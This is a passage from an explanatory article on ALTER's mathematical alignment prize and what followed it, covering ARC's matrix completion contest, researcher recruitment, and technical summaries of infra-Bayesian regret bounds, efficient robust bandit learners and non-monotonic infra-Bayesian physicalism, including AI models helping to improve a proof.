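Some people in the same discussion wanted Mowshowitz and Slepnev to continue. One argued that the number of entries would stop falling on its own, because each remaining entrant would have a better chance of winning. ALTER's rules weakened this effect, because a mathematician who read Kosoy's reply that nobody had entered yet would still have needed 12 points from the judges to win.

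Another commenter thought it might take more than a year of regular prizes before the most promising researchers invested in the necessary skills, because they would first want to see that the money was reliable. ALTER announced only one contest, so someone who spent most of the year learning infra-Bayesianism and had only a partial result by September 2023 had no later round to enter.

Several people in the discussion suggested supporting newcomers with mentors or gradual rewards instead of a single large prize. Kosoy offered to spend about four hours a week mentoring, especially people new to her agenda or related work, and asked how to let them know about the offer. She did not offer this to ALTER's contestants more than three years later.

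### ARC's matrix completion prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran a contest in 2023 that also ended without a full solution. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered 5,000 dollars for an answer to either of two precise mathematical questions within three months. One question concerned a square table of numbers with some entries missing. ARC wanted a fast way to determine whether the gaps can be filled so that the table is *positive semidefinite*, a condition that every table of correlations satisfies. For example, if A is perfectly correlated with B, and B with C, then A must be perfectly correlated with C, so a table with those first two correlations and a correlation of zero between A and C can't be completed. ARC would also pay for strong evidence that no sufficiently fast method exists.

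Nobody fully solved either problem, but ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500 each. Elad Hazan received one for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos received another for an analysis they had posted as a comment, and Shalev Ben-David received the third for showing how to reduce the question to a different calculation.

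ARC spent 1,500 dollars in total, 3% of what ALTER had offered, and concluded from the failure that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. The contest was also one of the reasons ARC stopped expecting the algorithms it was looking for to have a certain property. ALTER could not draw a similar conclusion about its own problems, because one unsuccessful entry, on one topic or perhaps two, provides almost no evidence about the rest of the list.

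The partial awards also reduced the risk for entrants. Someone could spend a few days on ARC's problem, post an observation and earn 500 dollars. ALTER's rules offered no money for a useful lemma, a counterexample or a good failed attempt, although these might have helped Kosoy identify people to hire. Small awards would have suited some topics better than others. A person can understand ARC's question about correlations in an afternoon and contribute one step, while a first small result in infra-Bayesian logic might take months of preparation.

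ARC published its results on 20 December 2023. It had wanted a method whose running time grows only with the number of correct digits in the answer. Christiano guessed that a weaker kind of solution, in which each extra digit can multiply the running time, was possible but would be challenging. Nineteen days later, Rico Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, presented solutions of the weaker kind.

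## Who worked on the problems afterwards

The people who started working on Kosoy's problems between 2023 and 2026 came mainly through mentoring and ordinary hiring. Nobody came through the fast track, because ALTER made no award. The contest's only entrant, whom ALTER has not named, may have been among these people, but there is no evidence that the prize brought anyone in.

### Ways into the agenda

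In November 2023, soon after the deadline, people at ALTER, MIRI, MATS and several other organizations published *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment* to compile a private list of people who might want to hear about jobs, seminars or places for doctoral students. ALTER wrote in its next update that the call had received "well over 100 responses" and that it had begun introducing people to one another.

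The call drew many more responses than the prize's one entry, but the two numbers measure different things. The form took a few minutes to fill in. The call also covered several research programmes, including developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training, so some respondents may have had no interest in Kosoy's agenda.

By the end of 2023, a new US project independent of ALTER had hired Gergely Szucs to work on the agenda. Ashgro, a non-profit that handles money and administration for smaller projects, sponsored it. According to ALTER, the project also managed the money ALTER had previously raised for an additional researcher. Szucs therefore probably got the post that ALTER was already trying to fill four months before the contest closed. He may also be the unnamed former MATS scholar who, according to Kosoy's *Agent foundations track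 in MATS*, had found a long-term position working on the agenda.

At about the same time, ALTER also received a grant of $339,900 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of which $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment. This was more than six times the prize, and enough to pay one mathematician for about five years at the lowest salary ALTER had advertised in 2022.

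In mid-2024, ALTER reported that the American project, by then called ALTER-US, had hired Alexander Appel, who was already a contributor.

Kosoy continued to mentor newcomers through MATS. She had planned an internship programme in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war and suggested that interested people apply to MATS instead. Two of her scholars, Hanna Gabor and Ali Cataltepe, published results in 2024.

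Later that year, Kosoy became a researcher at ALTER under a contract from ARIA, the British funding agency, through its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds mathematical work towards AI systems with safety guarantees. According to ALTER, Ashgro held the contract and ALTER, which employed Kosoy, was a subcontractor. She led the research and managed the American team. By June 2025, Appel was publishing as part of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which is probably the same team under a new name. MATS lists Kosoy as CORAL's research lead and as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa. Her doctorate covers the same research.

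Kosoy proposed a three-month mentorship in February 2025, but wrote in the comments on *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* that interest was "modest". She asked people who had decided not to apply why. One reader had put off the decision until after the online learning theory course. Another, Vinayak Pathak, wanted to see the list of projects first because applying would take a lot of time, and Kosoy added some examples. The programme never ran, but twenty months later Pathak was at CORAL and had written a paper with her, though how he came to be there is not public.

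In January 2026, Kosoy invited people to work with her through a summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, another organization that supports alignment research. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and again required experience proving original theorems. Exceptional fellows might receive a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if funding allowed. The summer fellowship is the closest later equivalent of the fast track, except that candidates work with a mentor before anyone decides whether to hire them.

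One group came to the subject from outside Kosoy's programmes. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored fourteen people through SPAR, a research mentorship programme, and together they built an infra-Bayesian agent in software.

### Regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses

Much of the published work since 2024 concerns how fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. It began with *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and its choices do not affect the situation it faces next, as with the bird and its levers. In Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set instead of a single distribution. She proved that, for a large class of such problems, an agent can keep its regret growing only like √T over T rounds.

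*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) developed a much more general theory. In each round, the agent chooses an action a and makes an observation, from which it calculates a reward between 0 and 1. For each action a, a hypothesis M gives a set M(a) of possible distributions for the observation. Any distribution in the set can occur, and which one does can depend on everything the agent has done. For example, a self-driving car can predict other cars partly from physics and common habits, but individual drivers may do almost anything within those limits.

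Let f(M, a) be the worst-case average reward of action a under hypothesis M. The benchmark for infra-Bayesian regret is T times the highest value of f(M, a). An action can also be a complete policy for a multi-step game or task, in which case each round is one attempt. Each attempt starts afresh, so the theory does not deal with permanent traps.

The central quantity generalizes the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A good learner should choose actions that yield either high reward or a lot of information. It can lose a lot of reward if some hypothesis predicts nearly the same observations as its current estimate but much more reward from a different action. The coefficient measures how much reward the learner can lose in this way if it chooses its actions as well as possible.

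Appel and Kosoy first had to decide when a set of distributions is close to the agent's estimate. They use

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ [ min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν) ]

where D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never give the same outcome. Suppose the agent estimates that a coin is fair, and a hypothesis allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is 0, because a fair coin is one of the coins it allows. The distance in the other direction is about 0.15, because the hypothesis also allows a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The first direction is the relevant one, since no number of tosses of a fair coin would refute the hypothesis.

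The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is then

dec(ε) = min over p, max over w of E[ max f(M, ·) − f(M̄, a) ]

subject to E[ D(M̄(a) → M(a))² ] ≤ ε²

Here M̄ is the agent's estimate, p gives the probability with which it chooses each action, and w assigns weights to the hypotheses M. The weights may add up to less than 1, which makes the coefficient "fuzzy". An earlier version counted a hypothesis only if it was within ε of the estimate, but in this one a hypothesis with a squared distance of 2ε² can still count with a weight of one half. Appel and Kosoy needed the softer limit because they could not prove any regret guarantee for hypotheses just beyond the sharp limit.

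In each round, their algorithm estimates M̄, calculates the best p and draws an action from it. It also discards any hypothesis that has been too far from its estimates in total. They prove that

Regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

The number β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to the true hypothesis, and α limits the total amount by which the estimates exaggerate the reward. Each limit may fail with probability δ.

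α needs separate treatment here, unlike in ordinary learning, where accurate estimates don't exaggerate much. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a lever yields at least 0.7 on average. The lever yields 0.8, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is compatible with the hypothesis, so its distance is 0 and the agent never has to correct it. The agent might go on choosing this lever over another that reliably yields 0.85.

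To control both kinds of error, Appel and Kosoy use a prediction market, as Kosoy had in her 2017 forecasting theorem. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits steadily if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate is far from it. One extra bettor is a pessimist, who profits if the market exaggerates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep winning, because that bettor would eventually own more than everything. For N hypotheses, this gives

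β = ln(2N/δ) and α = √T × [ 2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) ]

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, β is about 12, no matter how long the agent learns. A million hypotheses raise β only to about 19. Over 10,000 rounds, α is about 470, or less than 0.05 per round.

The regret then depends mostly on how quickly the coefficient shrinks as ε does. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the cost of estimation.

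| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret of the algorithm is at most about | Regret of any algorithm is at least about | Upper limit per round after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No limit from this theorem | 0.001 |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 0.03 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 0.1 |

The theory determines which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, but not their exact difficulty, because the limits in the middle columns don't meet. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough estimates are possible, this algorithm can keep its regret below a power of T with an exponent less than 1. No algorithm can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

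Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two cases. One was the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, where the regret bound had grown with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class. Their new bound grows in proportion to that number.

The other case is a Markov decision process in which the environment chooses the next state from a credal set. With S states, A actions, H steps per attempt and T attempts, they obtained a bound of roughly H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of H²∛(SAT²). The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S. Part of the difference in H comes from different assumptions about the size of the rewards. If we ignore H, constants and logarithms, the new bound is better after about S⁷A attempts, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

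This paper appears in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory. Publication there is evidence of its quality that an ALTER award could not have provided, because Appel and Kosoy were two of the four judges on ALTER's panel.

### Algorithms that a computer can run

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which an agent can calculate its actions in polynomial time. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the action to the average outcome. For instance, an equation might fix the sum of two coordinates of the average outcome without fixing either coordinate.

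The agent keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome it has learned to expect. It chooses the action whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. Since the ellipsoid starts small, the agent is optimistic at first and corrects itself when outcomes fall outside. If an action has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the agent tries that action to learn more.

In the simpler version, the agent repeats an action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n are possible. A block that leads to an enlargement may lose as much as n, while any other block loses about √n. Leaving out logarithms, the total regret is at most about

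n + T/√n

For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 are about right and limit the regret to roughly 20,000.

These fixed blocks waste time when the first few outcomes already show that the ellipsoid is wrong. In the better version, the agent checks after every outcome and ends the block once the evidence is strong enough. This reduces the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than a logarithmic factor, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which researchers had already proved that limit.

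The result partly answers the complaint that infra-Bayesian agents had no practical class of hypotheses, but the class is narrow. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the actions can form an arbitrary polytope (a solid with flat faces). A simplex is the natural shape when there is a finite list of possible outcomes with unknown probabilities, so the class excludes some very simple problems. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would have trouble finding the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

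Rapoport's group took a more experimental approach. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. An infradistribution is usually an infinite set, but the program stores only its corners. For the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, two distributions are enough. Updating maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. The program can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by pooling their corners and planning for the worst case.

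In tests, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents when no probabilities were available for part of the environment, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It shows that the definitions can be implemented on a computer, but not yet that they are useful in a complicated world.

### Physicalism without the monotonicity principle

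The main advance on a prize topic was in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Under the 2021 theory, an agent could never conclude that the universe was not running a given program, so it behaved as if no computation were bad. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren 2025) gives definitions that remove this restriction. Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's husband, credits her with all of the mathematics, which she had already outlined in a short forum note. He could not have entered the contest because he was the partner of a judge.

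The new theory starts by defining a reasonable belief about which programs the universe runs. As before, y assigns an output to every program, and the universe runs a program if its output is the same throughout the set α of such assignments. A *computationalist hypothesis* is a set of weightings of pairs (y, α), each with a total weight of at most 1. The set must be closed and convex, and must include every weighting that is smaller than one of its members. It must also meet two conditions:

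1. In every pair with positive weight, y belongs to α.
2. Take any weighting in the set and any rule that replaces each y with another. After the replacement, discard the pairs in which the new y is outside α. The resulting weighting must also be in the set.

The second condition prevents an agent from being sure of the result of a computation that the universe never runs. If a hypothesis allows y = 1 together with α = {1, 2, 3}, it must also allow y = 2 and y = 3 with the same α. In Ogren's example, an agent can't know that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

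One consequence is that running a program only under a certain condition reveals other programs. For example, suppose a machine starts a simulation if and only if a certain large number is prime. Any computationalist hypothesis that includes this fact must also imply that the universe determines whether the number is prime.

The 2021 bridge transform produces every triple of y, α and physical state x that is compatible with the agent's beliefs. If it allows a set α, it also allows any smaller set that still contains y, including the set containing only y, for which the universe runs everything. The new *conservative bridge transform* removes these extra possibilities:

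1. It starts with all the weightings that the old transform allows.
2. It keeps those in which α is as large as possible, meaning that the universe runs as few programs as possible.
3. It applies every replacement rule from the second condition and adds the results.
4. It adds all mixtures of these weightings, their limits, and every smaller weighting.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and simulates somebody's suffering, so the loss is 10 if the universe runs it. A screen either always shows the output or always stays blank.

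| Physical world | Old transform | Worst-case loss | Conservative transform | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the output | Program is running | 10 | Program is running | 10 |
| The screen stays blank | Program may be running | 10 | Program is not running | 0 |

Under the new transform, an agent that can choose between these worlds has a reason to prefer the blank screen, which it lacked under the old one.

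Ogren proves that the conservative transform always gives a computationalist hypothesis and can produce every such hypothesis, including ones in which certain programs are not running. Applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis leaves it unchanged. Intersections and mixtures of these hypotheses are also computationalist. Ogren calls such facts weak evidence that the definition is natural. ALTER wanted a new definition to have properties of this kind.

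A disadvantage of the new transform is that narrowing an agent's beliefs, which should only remove possibilities, can add one. In the blank world, if the agent's belief narrows to the single output 0, the conservative transform implies that the program is running, which it had previously excluded. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that knows an output must have got it from a computation. But it also means that the transform had treated complete ignorance about the program as proof that the program had no effect on the physical world.

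The theory still covers only finite sets of programs and physical states. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the theory's biggest gap. Nobody has found a definition of regret for a physicalist agent that would make learning possible, so there are no regret bounds for physicalist agents like those Appel and Kosoy proved for other infra-Bayesian agents. Ogren also suggests looking for a short list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which would show whether the present definition is the right one.

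Szucs worked on another question the 2021 article left open. His *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from the first half of 2024, uses the theory to interpret quantum mechanics in terms of which computations the universe runs. Kosoy asked the question that led to it and contributed several of the main ideas.

### Results set against the prize topics

Kosoy also published *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), in which a learner may predict several labels at once. The prediction counts as correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis allows all of the others. Suppose a traffic light can turn red or amber next, but not green. If it turns red, "red or amber" was correct, while "red or green" was a mistake. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N predictions is always constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N.

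This work came out of Kosoy's search for a language of hypotheses that is both expressive and practical, a problem she described as "still very much open" in her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. In the same review, she praised the results of her two MATS scholars. Cataltepe found what she considered a rather elegant way to account for running time in string machines, one of the agenda's formal models of computation. Gabor wrote about infra-Bayesian haggling, which did not exist when ALTER drew up its list. Kosoy thought it the most promising direction for dealing with systems of several agents.

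| Author | Route | Result | Prize topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szucs | Job at the American project | Interpretation of quantum mechanics | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| Ogren | Married to Kosoy, who did the mathematics | Conservative bridge transform | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| Gabor | MATS | Infra-Bayesian haggling | Population games and superrationality, by a new approach |
| Cataltepe | MATS | Running time in string machines | None directly |
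| Kosoy | Founder of the agenda | *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | None directly |
| Kosoy | Founder of the agenda | *Ambiguous Online Learning* | None directly |
| Appel and Kosoy | Appel took a job at the American project | General theory of infra-Bayesian regret | None directly |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Pathak joined CORAL | Efficient learner for a special case | None directly |
| Aryal and colleagues | SPAR | Working infra-Bayesian agent | None directly |

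Six of the nine results fall outside the eight topics, although some may help with them. For example, the presence of other agents is a main reason for studying incomplete hypotheses, so better regret bounds could eventually lead to results about population games. ALTER may have left regret bounds off the list because Kosoy was already spending most of her time on them in 2022.

Since the contest, there has been no sign of published progress on the agency measure, value learning, infra-Bayesian logic or traps. The same is true of the original conjectures about superrationality, which haggling replaced with a different approach. Kosoy described several developments in Turing reinforcement learning, now the theory of metacognitive agents, in short notes and a recorded talk, but wrote in her review that an in-depth analysis was still pending. The topics that an entrant could have started without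 learning infra-Bayesianism have therefore not progressed more than the rest.

### AI systems as possible solvers

In that review, which she wrote more than a year after the contest, Kosoy said that the agenda still had more open problems than researchers and that "the number of (competent) researchers is still the bottleneck". Scott Aaronson has since reported that AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so a shortage of human researchers may come to matter less.

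Two other reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about what automated research would mean for work like Kosoy's. One pointed out that people who hope to automate alignment research need to decide what the automated researchers should work on, and thought solving the problems she posed might be one of their main tasks. The other liked the agenda but thought theoretical work on the safety of AIXI-like agents was overrated compared with plans that rely on automation.

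AI has already contributed to one result. Kosoy and Pathak worked on their paper for a few months, often brainstorming with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and later GPT 6. They proved the NP-hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT 6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback. The paper's account of this work doesn't mention a formal proof checker such as Lean, and there is no sign that anyone has used an automated theorem prover on the prize's topics.

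Few of the prize topics have as clear a target as the bound that GPT 6 Astra improved. Kosoy and Pathak had already defined the setting and built a working algorithm, and the known limit of √T showed how much improvement was possible.
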